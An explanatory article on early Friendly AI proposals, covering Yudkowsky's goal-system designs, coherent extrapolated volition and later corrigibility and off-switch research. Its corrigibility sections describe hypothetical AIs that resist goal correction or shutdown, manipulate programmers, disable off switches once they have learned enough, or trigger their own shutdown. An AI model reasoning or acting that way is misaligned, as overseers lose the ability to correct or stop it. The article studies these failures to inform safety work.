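# How early Friendly AI proposals divided an AI into a world model, a goal system and a way of extrapolating human wishes

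## The Singularity Institute and the three parts of its proposed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, coined the term Friendly AI for AI systems that plan and act in the real world in ways that benefit people without harming them. He developed the idea at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that published designs for such a system between 2001 and about 2011. The designs divide the AI's work among three parts. A world model represents how things are and predicts the results of each action. A goal system contains the AI's goals and ranks the predicted outcomes by them. The third part, added in 2004, is an extrapolation procedure that works out what people would want under better conditions, for instance if they knew more. Yudkowsky expected each part to provide a different kind of safety, and much of the later dispute over his proposals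 is about whether anyone can build or trust the parts separately.

### The institute and its texts

Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer-run wiki. The mission in its tax filings up to 2006 was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders meant to build the AI themselves, not just advise others who might. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to California in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI has since given up hope that the technical work will finish in time, and argues for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the problem.

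The Singularity Institute was never large. In early 2011 its staff told Karnofsky (2011), who interviewed them for the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they spent about $500,000 a year and were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI. They thought the project could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team. Karnofsky replied that he saw few impressive achievements, such as patents or commercially viable innovations, and that he was far from convinced the institute had the right team or approach. Yudkowsky had earlier started a programming language, Flare, but dropped it after deciding it was the wrong problem to solve. Ten years after the first design, the institute had not begun building the AI. The case for the designs rests on argument, and most of the evidence about them comes from AI systems that other people later built using different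 methods.

Yudkowsky wrote nearly all of the designs himself. The main texts are these:

- Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the goal system of a Friendly AI at close to book length.
- Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described the subsystems that a designed mind would need in order to think at all.
- Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the AI act on what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and thought longer.
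- Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) put the problem to readers of an academic volume on global catastrophes.
- His conference paper "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI" (2011) argued that human values are too complicated for a simple goal to capture.

### A seed AI that a small team designs by hand

The machine in these texts is a seed AI, a program that can understand and improve its own code and so grow far beyond its first version. In 2001 Yudkowsky took as his default case a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then develops technologies such as nanotechnology about as fast as physics allows. He planned around this case because he thought it was both the most likely and the conservative one, much as an engineer designing a toll bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.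 On these assumptions, the AI reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours, and its makers must avoid every error they could not undo.

Because of that expectation, Yudkowsky ruled out any safety measure that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. A self-improving system would sooner or later outgrow the limit and discover the truth. The makers therefore cannot protect themselves by tampering with the world model. They have to aim for a model that is as accurate as possible and seek safety in what the AI does with accurate beliefs.

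Yudkowsky expected a private research team, not a large industry, to build the seed AI. He had posted a strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, in January 2000. A later notice on it shortened the technological timeline to the stages of the team's seed AI, because a better understanding of the problem might reduce the resources needed. Eleven years later the institute still hoped to gather such a team.

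Yudkowsky meant "design" literally. His 2002 paper contrasted engineers with evolution. Evolution can produce a complex organ only if each step towards it is already useful, whereas an engineer can plan several components at once because they will be useful together. He expected a successful AI to begin as crude subsystems that already fit together, and then to use its limited intelligence in building the rest. He sorted the subsystems into five levels (code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation) and dismissed the search for one simple principle behind intelligence as "physics envy".

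By 2004 Yudkowsky was also defending hand design on safety grounds. His list of easy ways to wipe out the human species included trying things until some of them work, without necessarily understanding why, and then combining them into a system that improves itself. It also included directed evolution, which he considered dangerous because it keeps no fixed target. He argued that more computing power makes both methods easier but does nothing for Friendly AI. The AI industry later moved much closer to what he had warned against, and the institute had to change its own plans accordingly.

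### Fred, the assistant and the diamond

An example from the 2004 paper is small enough to show all the parts at work. Fred faces two boxes, A and B, and exactly one of them contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks an assistant for box A. The assistant knows that the diamond is in box B and wants to be helpful. (In the paper the assistant is Yudkowsky himself, but a machine would face the same choice.)

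The assistant's world model contains the fact that the diamond is in box B and the prediction that Fred will be disappointed if he opens box A. Its goal system contains the aim of helping Fred. Neither determines what "helping" means when Fred has asked for the empty box, so the assistant also needs an extrapolation procedure. The procedure is short in this case. The assistant works out that Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's "volition", as distinct from his decision to take box A.

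Once the assistant knows Fred's volition, it still has to choose how to act. It could advise Fred to change his request, open both boxes so that he can look, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. To choose, it has to go back to the world model to forecast the results of each action and to the goal system to rank them.

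A fault in any of the three parts can lead an assistant to give Fred the wrong box, but for a different reason. If the assistant has a false world model, he wants to help but hands over box A because he believes the diamond is in it. If he has a bad goal, he knows the diamond is elsewhere and hands over box A so that he can keep the diamond for himself. If he has true beliefs and wants to help, but has no procedure for working out Fred's wishes from his words, he hands over box A because Fred asked for it.

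The proposal divides the AI by job, and the jobs do not have to be done by separate pieces of machinery. When Yudkowsky drew goals and predictions as boxes joined by lines in 2001, he warned that a box need not correspond to any data structure, and that the diagram resembled the AI's thoughts about as closely as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. The extrapolation procedure also depends on the world model. In the 2004 account, the AI combines what it knows of Fred's brain with whatever else it knows, such as the location of the diamond, to compute what Fred would want. A false belief about which box holds the diamond would therefore distort both the AI's forecast of what handing over a box will do and its estimate of what Fred would ask for.

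### Expected utility

Decision theory has a standard formula that keeps the jobs of the world model and the goal system apart. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all possible outcomes *o*.

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that outcome *o* follows if the AI takes action *a*. U(*o*), the utility of *o*, measures how good that outcome is by the AI's own standard. For each action, the AI multiplies P by U for every outcome and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total. P belongs to the world model and U to the goal system.

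Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the diamond is in box B, and gives a utility of 1 to Fred getting the diamond and 0 to Fred getting an empty box. Handing over box B has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and handing over box A has 0.1, so the assistant hands over box B. If its confidence in box B falls to 20%, the expected utilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and it hands over box A even though its goal has not changed. It also hands over box A if it is still 90% sure of box B but the two utilities are swapped, so that it prefers Fred to get an empty box.

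Yudkowsky made the same point in 2001 with the example of a sponge. A mind that wants a wet sponge and knows what water does will put the sponge in water. So will a mind that wants a burnt sponge and believes that water burns things. Anyone who watches only their behaviour cannot tell the two minds apart until the second learns what water does and looks for a fire instead. A seed AI's early good behaviour may likewise come from a bad goal combined with a mistaken belief, which is worrying because the AI will learn a great deal after its makers last inspect it.

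The 2001 book's underlying ideal is that an AI with enough computing power could make every decision by predicting how well each possible action would fulfil its final goals, with lesser goals serving only as shortcuts. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a paper by institute staff, more explicitly defines the goal system of an advanced AI as a utility function over states of affairs in the world. The paper contrasts this with the reinforcement learners of the time, whose only goal was to maximize a reward signal, and which might therefore seize control of the signal instead of doing anything useful. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that human psychology does not run on utility functions, so expressing human wishes as a utility function already distorts them a little.

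As the AI learns, it updates P by Bayesian updating. For each hypothesis, it multiplies the hypothesis's previous probability by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Bayes' rule can give surprising answers. In Yudkowsky's 2001 illustration, 1% of people have cancer, and a test misses 2% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 98 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 without it. Only 98 of the 1,088 people who test positive have cancer, so a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 1% to about 9%. Most people who hear the problem, including doctors, say 90%. Yudkowsky considered the rule the ultimate link between what an AI senses and everything in its world model.

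### Why better predictions do not mend a bad goal

Bayesian updating revises P but, in the plain formula, leaves U unchanged, so an AI can become better informed while its goal stays just as wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a very capable machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips will use its capability to make more paperclips. Its capability gives no reason to expect that it will be honest, decide at some point that it has made enough, or yield to a moral argument. They infer that the makers must get the goal system right before the AI improves itself beyond their control.

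According to MIRI's history, its founders originally aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and their focus shifted to the problem of such an AI's goals between 2000 and 2003. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky writes that a "philosophical blunder" he made at sixteen led him to think that a Friendly AI needed only a powerful enough self-improving process. He says he didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

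The formula explains why an AI's makers may not be able to replace a wrong goal later. Imagine that the assistant expects to make ten more deliveries, and that Fred's cousin offers to rewrite its goal so that it brings diamonds to the cousin. The assistant forecasts that Fred will get about nine diamonds if it refuses and none if it accepts. It scores both futures by the goal it has now, so it refuses. The same calculation that protects the goal from a thief would also lead the assistant to refuse an honest programmer who has noticed a mistake in the goal. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that a self-modifying AI with a constant utility function "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function", and that this had led him to look for a goal that people could still correct however the AI rewrote itself. He therefore wanted the goal system both to hold on to its goal and to accept repairs, two requirements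 that conflict.

A goal system also needs a good target. The 2004 paper ranks three tasks by theoretical difficulty. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a well-specified target fixed while the AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward. Choosing "something nice to do with the AI", which is the job of the extrapolation procedure, comes in the middle. He called designing a framework in which the target does not automatically kill everyone "the hard part". His example is an AI trained to make humans smile that ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Its makers wanted happy people but gave it a different goal, so the failure did not come from a poor choice of moral philosophy.

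The table gives the purpose of each part. The guarantees in it are aims that Yudkowsky did not claim to have achieved. In 2004 he wrote that he would trust no design until he saw that it worked.

| Part | Job | Guarantee it was meant to give |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Represents how things are and predicts what would follow from each action (supplies P) | True predictions |
| Goal system | Holds what the AI is trying to bring about and ranks predicted outcomes by it (supplies U) | A goal that the AI keeps as it rewrites itself, and that people can still correct |
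| Extrapolation procedure | Works out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer (supplies the content of U) | A goal worth having |

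## The 2001 design: a final goal that the AI must find out

For an AI to keep its goal and still accept repairs to it, it needs its own reason to let people make the repairs. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky looked for that reason in uncertainty. He distinguished supergoals, which an AI wants for their own sake, from subgoals, which it wants only because it predicts that they will lead to a supergoal. Suppose an AI pursues subgoal S1 because it expects S1 to bring about supergoal G1. If it learns that S1 does nothing for G1, it has no reason to keep pursuing S1. It can foresee this, so it has no objection to a rule that it will drop S1 if it learns that S1 doesn't help.

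An AI that is certain of its supergoals has no such flexibility about them, like Fred's assistant when the cousin offered to rewrite its goal. In Yudkowsky's own example, an AI has the supergoals G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to delete G3. The AI stops them, because if it later worked only for G1 and G2, it would fulfil only two of its three present goals.

Adding a higher goal of keeping the programmers satisfied with the goal system would not fix this. In a dialogue imagined by Yudkowsky, a programmer tells his AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. With the higher goal in place, the AI accepts that it has misunderstood. It then offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction, since that would fulfil the higher goal better than any change to its code. The AI is as certain of the new goal as it was of the old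 one, and just as dangerous.

### Friendliness as something outside the AI

Yudkowsky's alternative was external reference semantics, in which the AI treats its supergoal as a fallible description of something outside itself. He compared this to an AI's beliefs about the sky. A self-modifying AI can change the colour stored in its concept of the sky to green, but the sky stays blue. He listed three things that an AI might mean by "I am trying to achieve Friendliness":

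- It might mean whatever its concept of Friendliness happens to contain. The AI could then replace the contents with something easier to achieve and count that as success. Yudkowsky called this wireheading, a failure in which the AI pursues the indicator of success instead of success itself.
- It might mean a fixed description, such as fulfilling people's requests without violating their wishes. The AI would then have no reason to swap the description for an easier one, because the resulting future would not fit the description it has now. For the same reason, it would stop a programmer from correcting the description.
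- It might mean an outside thing that the description only approximates. Editing the description does not change the outside thing, so the AI gains nothing by deceiving itself. It can accept a programmer's correction as information about what it was trying to achieve all along.

Under external reference semantics, the AI learns about Friendliness by Bayesian updating, with the programmers' statements as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts out 90% sure that some action is Friendly. It believes that the programmers rarely mislabel an action and that they comment more often on bad actions than on good ones. Its confidence rises to 99.86% if they type that the action is Friendly and falls to 0.1% if they type that it is unFriendly. If they type nothing, its confidence rises to 95.24%, because they would probably have objected to a bad action.

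The AI also needs a reason to keep listening to its programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of producing a future that fits the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct. Yudkowsky gives that future a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually doesn't change the AI's choice, because it lowers the score of almost every plan in the same proportion, but it matters when a plan affects what the AI can learn. If the AI silences its programmers, it may never discover that its description is wrong, so it has a reason to keep them able to speak, which lets its later self act on a better description.

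The AI can have a reason to ask the programmers even if it doesn't know what it is missing. Suppose Friendliness could be either X or Y, and the AI would choose correctly 90% of the time after asking but only 50% of the time without asking. Asking is then better whether X or Y is right. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to accept correction because of this kind of reasoning, without a separate command to obey.

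The proposal moves most of the final goal into the world model. In the plain formula for expected utility, U is fixed and the AI is uncertain only about outcomes. Here the AI has several candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and so on, and assigns a probability to each:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(U*ᵢ*) × P(*o* | *a*) × U*ᵢ*(*o*), summed over all candidates *i* and outcomes *o*.

The goal system still has to make the AI pursue whichever candidate goal is right, and either it or another part of the design has to determine what counts as evidence for a candidate. The AI can now correct a mistake in a candidate by learning, as it would any other false belief. A mistake in the rule of evidence is harder to correct, because the AI uses that rule to interpret everything the programmers tell it.

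### When a probability is only a strength

Yudkowsky warned that a system could attach adjustable numbers to its supergoals and still lack external reference semantics. The numbers might only set how strongly the AI weighs each goal, and he wrote that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one."

It is hard to tell from a single decision whether an AI is uncertain which goal is right or is compromising between goals. An AI that gives 0.6 to one goal and 0.4 to another will choose the same action whether the numbers are its confidence in each goal or the weights in a compromise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) noted a more general result in *The Off-Switch Game*: an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with an average over the possible reward functions and behave exactly as before.

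Whether the numbers are probabilities or strengths matters when something can change them. Suppose that the number for goal B rises whenever the words "B is Friendly" arrive from the keyboard. If the number is a probability, the AI gains nothing by typing the words itself, because its own typing is no evidence about B. If the number is a strength, an AI that scores the future by the strengths it will have later can do well by typing whatever favours the goal that is easiest to achieve. An AI that scores the future by its present strengths will instead try to block the keyboard, much as the AI with three certain goals blocked its programmers. Yudkowsky expected that in a carelessly defined system, the signals that adjust the goals would become the real goals.

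Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described the same ambiguity in later proposals for AI systems that learn their values. Such a system can be modelled as one agent with a probability distribution over values, or as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to choose the next agent's values. The problem is easier to see in the series, because each agent already has values when it chooses, and those values give it a reason to choose a successor that shares them.

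### Learning from the programmers' reasons

External reference semantics does not explain how the programmers know about Friendliness. Yudkowsky's answer was shaper/anchor semantics, which directs the AI to look for the principles behind the programmers' statements. A shaper is a principle or other influence that produces someone's moral conclusions. An anchor is a conclusion whose causes the AI does not fully know, so the AI treats it as a clue to those causes.

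He illustrated the idea with an AI that controls traffic. Its programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that each vehicle should travel to its destination at 40 miles per hour. After thousands of these statements, a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they have mentioned vehicle 4,145. If the AI treats every statement as a separate fact, it has no basis for deciding what that vehicle should do. If it looks for a common cause of the statements, it can infer that the programmers had a general rule in mind and send the vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour.

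The same method could correct a programmer's bad reasoning. Suppose she calls an action moral, and the AI works out that she reached this conclusion from a sound principle and a false factual belief. The AI keeps the principle, replaces the false belief with a true one, and draws whatever conclusion now follows, even if she has not noticed her mistake.

Yudkowsky hoped that the deepest shapers were common to nearly all people. He imagined a proposal that a Friendly AI give only half weight to the requests of people whose surnames begin with P. Most listeners would want to know what those people had done to deserve it. This demand for a relevant difference is a shaper, and it rules out many arbitrary preferences that a programmer might try to pass on. Two people with different moral views might therefore teach two AIs that disagreed less than they did. Yudkowsky admitted that inferring shapers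 takes great intelligence. An AI might still be bad at it when it first became able to improve itself rapidly, which is when its makers would most need it to work.

### Repairing the design itself

An AI's architecture might also have a fault that neither better evidence nor better moral principles would correct. For that case, Yudkowsky proposed causal validity semantics, in which the AI treats its own design as a possibly faulty copy of what its makers intended. He compared this to someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen. The q was not part of the plan, so the typist deletes it. A programming bug, a stray particle that flips a bit in memory or a badly conceived goal system can likewise make the AI differ from what its makers intended. The AI should try to become what they meant to build. If they later decided that causal validity semantics was itself a mistake,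 the AI should agree to remove it.

He wanted this to protect the AI even if it lost confidence in its programmers. The AI learns that its programmers' statements are reliable from the programmers themselves. Because this is circular, their assurances cannot remove a doubt that the AI has independent grounds for. If it reads about human nature and concludes that there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers systematically overstate their confidence, it will not be more than 99.8% confident in anything they tell it. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it may come to doubt almost everything they have taught it.

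Yudkowsky's safeguard was a principle he thought people already used in moral reasoning: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." An AI that concludes its makers were hopelessly wrong about morality must also doubt the goals it got from them. A new goal that appeared through a programming error would be no better justified. But under this principle the makers' own goals also need a valid cause, as do the causes of those goals, and so on back to an Earth without life or purpose. Yudkowsky said he was "still slightly shaky" on how to stop this regress. He had reached his conclusion about causal validity only by April 2001 and called it "still very tentative".

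Even an AI that accepts correction may accept it too late. In a later version of the dialogue, an AI with causal validity semantics agrees that the programmer's new instructions are probably better than his old ones, but it has already transformed the American Midwest while they were talking. Only the AI in the final version asks what he meant before acting. Yudkowsky gives that AI a better grasp of external reference, some ethical rules and practice on similar cases. It reasons that a ten-second delay does little harm if it has understood the programmer correctly and prevents a disaster if it has misunderstood him.

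### What MIRI later required of a correctable AI

Yudkowsky had described these mechanisms in prose and examples. Fourteen years later, he co-wrote a paper that tried to state the requirements mathematically. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The AI must tolerate attempts to change it or switch it off, and preferably help with them. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

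Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about the utility function would be enough to make an AI accept correction. They imagined programmers who tell an AI to maximize people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The programmers assume that they can stop any alarming behaviour by saying that they are dissatisfied. The AI studies whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, then resists being switched off because that would stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about which drug works best but not about whether to maximize satisfaction, so the programmers can correct its beliefs about what satisfies people but cannot change its goal.

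The paper also rejected penalties for deception, since an AI that still has an incentive to mislead its makers will search for methods the penalty does not cover. It compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. The paper's goal was an AI with no incentive to resist correction, and it studied a simplified version of the problem in which the only form of correction is a shutdown button.

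In the model, the AI acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. If nobody presses the button, the AI follows its normal utility function, U_N. If somebody does, another function, U_S, rewards it for shutting down. The size of this reward is difficult to choose. If it is too low, the AI will accept some loss to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the AI will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something frightening.

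A technique called utility indifference, which Armstrong had developed, tries to balance the two cases. It adds a correction to U_S that depends on the AI's first action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[U_S | pressed; *a*],

where E is the expected value. With this correction, the AI expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, and it does shut down if someone presses it. But it also becomes unwilling to accept even a trivial inconvenience to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button. The correction compensates it for whatever is lost at shutdown, so it has no reason to care about that loss.

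The same correction gives the AI a reason to press its own button. Suppose that it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because it evaluates its actions only by the cases in which the button is not pressed, and those are now all heads. The authors concluded that they had no solution that met all their requirements, even for this simple form of correction.

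Some later work drops the attempt to balance the two utilities. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that their design can overcome the objection that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, approached the problem by making the AI uncertain about its goal, as Yudkowsky had in 2001. In their off-switch game, a robot is designed to benefit a human but has incomplete information about what she values. It can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off.

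Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options have these expected values:

- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if the human reliably vetoes a bad action and allows a good one.

The robot therefore gains 4 by waiting. It allows the veto because the human's decision depends on something the robot does not know. If the off switch worked at random, waiting could never be better than the robot's best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a fully rational human, and that it strictly gains whenever it thinks the action might be either good or bad for her. So Yudkowsky's informal argument for keeping the programmers able to speak has a mathematical counterpart, at least under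 these conditions.

The gain shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Let her make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The value of waiting is then

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5. If she is wrong 40% of the time, it is worth 2, the same as acting without her permission. Above 40%, the robot does better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

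Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies defers more but helps the human less. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the robot having a good model of what the human might value. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that errors in the robot's reward function can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the more general theory behind the game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximize a human's reward without being told what that reward is.) For example, suppose an action is worth −10 to the human, but the programmers have allowed only for values of +5 and +10. When she reaches for the switch, the robot can interpret this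 only as a mistake, because both values in its model make the action worth taking.

Carey argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that the programmers have correctly built one small module that they can verify. The off-switch result assumes that they have got an entire reward function and probability distribution right, and if they could be confident of that, they would have much less need for an off switch.

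### When the AI has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of the off-switch game, which is that the robot can learn what the human values only from her decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. In the example above, a robot that could discover the action's true value without any penalty would expect 6 from doing so, but only 5 from waiting for a human who is wrong 10% of the time.

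In *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky made this the centre of his objection to the approach. He considered an AI that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct but believes that people know. At first it may seem willing to let them shut it down, since their wish to do so suggests that it has chosen the wrong function. But it would do better to learn the correct function by observing people and then pursue it directly. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. An AI that foresees this also has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it will still be running when it has finished learning.

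In the numerical example, a robot that has learned the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting. It gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human, since that is also worth 10, and waiting for a human who is wrong 10% of the time is worth only 9. If the robot has learned the action is worth −10, it won't act, even without a veto.

This is harmless if the robot has learned what humans truly value. Yudkowsky agreed that if someone could specify a starting point from which an AI would reliably learn true human values, people could let it improve itself at any speed. He wrote that as of 2017 every formal proposal for such a starting point had quickly failed. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the AI's rule for learning values is correct. An AI with a bad rule can become fully informed and still settle on the wrong goal. It would then resist changes to the rule for the same reason that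 an AI with a fixed goal resists changes to that goal.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the disagreement between MIRI and the Berkeley group, gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The only thing it doesn't know is which colour that is. People can correct its beliefs about the colour, but no such correction will make it reconsider making paperclips.

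Designers might try to keep the AI from ever learning enough to stop deferring to people. Yudkowsky replied that if the AI can learn little about the right goal from people's behaviour, it also has little reason to think that they would pursue that goal better than it would. If some uncertainty remains that no observation could resolve, the AI will average over the possible goals and act as though it had a fixed one. The supposed probabilities then act as strengths, or weights on each possible goal, as he had warned in 2001.

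An AI can run out of useful evidence before it knows what someone wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a version of this for a robot that infers a person's goal from what she does. If every action that is best for her true goal is also best for some other goal, seeing her take one cannot make the robot certain of the true goal, even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose box B contains both a diamond and a letter. If Fred chooses box B, his assistant cannot tell which of them he wants, and watching him choose it again will not help if he would make the same choice for either reason. To show which one he wants, Fred would have to do something else, such as take out the diamond and leave the letter.

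An AI that still wanted correction after considering all the evidence would have to believe that its own best conclusion was likely to be worse than its programmers'. Yudkowsky did not know how to build that belief into an AI. If the AI sees the programmers approaching the off switch, it can revise its view of what they want and trust the revised view. He thought that Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory, might help. In it, Death, who predicts people's choices almost perfectly, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. The traveller cannot escape by changing his mind after the warning, because Death has already allowed for that. A corrigible AI would need a similar belief about its own reasoning, but it could still choose to shut down.

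## The 2004 design: predicting what humanity would want

Under external reference semantics, the AI was to look for Friendliness outside itself, but the 2001 book was vague about what it would find there. The AI had to start from its programmers' statements and infer the principles behind them. In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a definition that gave the programmers' opinions no special weight. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI acts on the wishes humanity would share if people knew more and had thought for longer. The Foresight Institute (2004), a nanotechnology organization, published his announcement of the essay, which he first called "Collective Volition".

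Yudkowsky had ranked three problems by difficulty, and CEV addresses only the middle one, choosing something nice to do with the AI. It assumes that the makers can preserve an abstract invariant (a property of the goal system that stays the same however the AI rewrites itself) and that they have found a kind of invariant that doesn't kill everyone. If the invariant were a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them, the AI might fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers recording its total reward, however good its makers' intentions were.

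He therefore compared arguing about the AI's target to planning the victory party before winning the revolution. Members of his mailing list, SL4, could point out problems with the proposal for free, but they had to donate $10 to the institute for 48 hours of arguing about what CEV would decide, or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity.

### What Fred would want

In the simplest case of the procedure, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gave several reasons why handing over box A would not help Fred. CEV generalizes one of them, which is that Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

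The extrapolation here is so short that people skip it and say that Fred wants box B. It becomes much longer if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is how to write a Friendly AI's code. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he cannot yet ask. Chance events could produce different Freds who wrote different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them. Yet he already has wishes that bear on the question. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

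Yudkowsky called the rule for working out Fred's volition from his brain "the dynamic". A program could be called a volition-extrapolating dynamic and still use the wrong rule, such as imagining Fred replaced by a potted plant and reading his wishes from how its leaves move. Yudkowsky expected the makers to teach the right rule to an AI that was already generally intelligent, because he thought writing it as an ordinary program would be hopeless.

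Yudkowsky did not recommend that Fred's friends treat him this way. People extrapolate each other badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good", so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept that. Yudkowsky thought a machine powerful enough to grant any wish called for different precautions. He saw little moral difference between shooting Fred and having the machine warn him that his wish would kill him, then grant it because he insisted.

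### Four changes to a mind

The procedure starts with a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the prediction requires. (Whether such a model would itself be a person was a difficulty that Yudkowsky left open.) The AI then predicts how the person's wishes would change under four conditions:

- **"Knew more".** Fred learns that the diamond is in box B and asks for box B.
- **"Thought faster".** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, he would see and prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also meant this condition to cover thinking more intelligently.
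- **"Were more the people we wished we were".** Fred decides to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people. The AI finds in Fred's mind that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so his volition does not include the murder.
- **"Had grown up farther together".** People form their wishes in company, so the AI has to predict how they would influence one another, and not what each would become alone in a padded cell.

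The AI tries to approximate the result of actually making the changes to a person, for instance by giving her new knowledge, having her think for a year, or letting her grow up for another fifty years and then seeing what she believed.

Each person's own wishes also determine what the AI extrapolates. The AI works out whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what kind of AI his volition would favour. Yudkowsky was careful about the order of these steps because some orders are circular. The AI cannot start by predicting how Fred would define wisdom if he were wiser, since it doesn't yet know what would make him wiser. It can predict how he would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster. A Fred who is wiser by that definition can then supply a better one, and so on, with each step taking the extrapolation further from the real Fred.

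Yudkowsky later restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a website for explanations of AI alignment. In this version, the extrapolation changes a single person in only three ways: they know more, have considered more arguments, and know themselves better, with some gain in self-control. Yudkowsky acknowledged that self-control raises the further question of which parts of a person should control the others.

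### Spread, muddle and distance

The AI would predict some wishes more reliably than others. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust a prediction, which he called ad hoc.

Spread is high when a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable. If the best forecast gives someone a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, there is spread in her volition. Spread may come from real randomness, from facts the AI lacks, or from calculations too large to finish. Uncertainty about what sort of person she wants to become can add spread to millions of smaller decisions.

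Muddle is the degree to which a person's volition contradicts itself. Someone has a muddled volition about bananas if he would not want a banana after getting one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.

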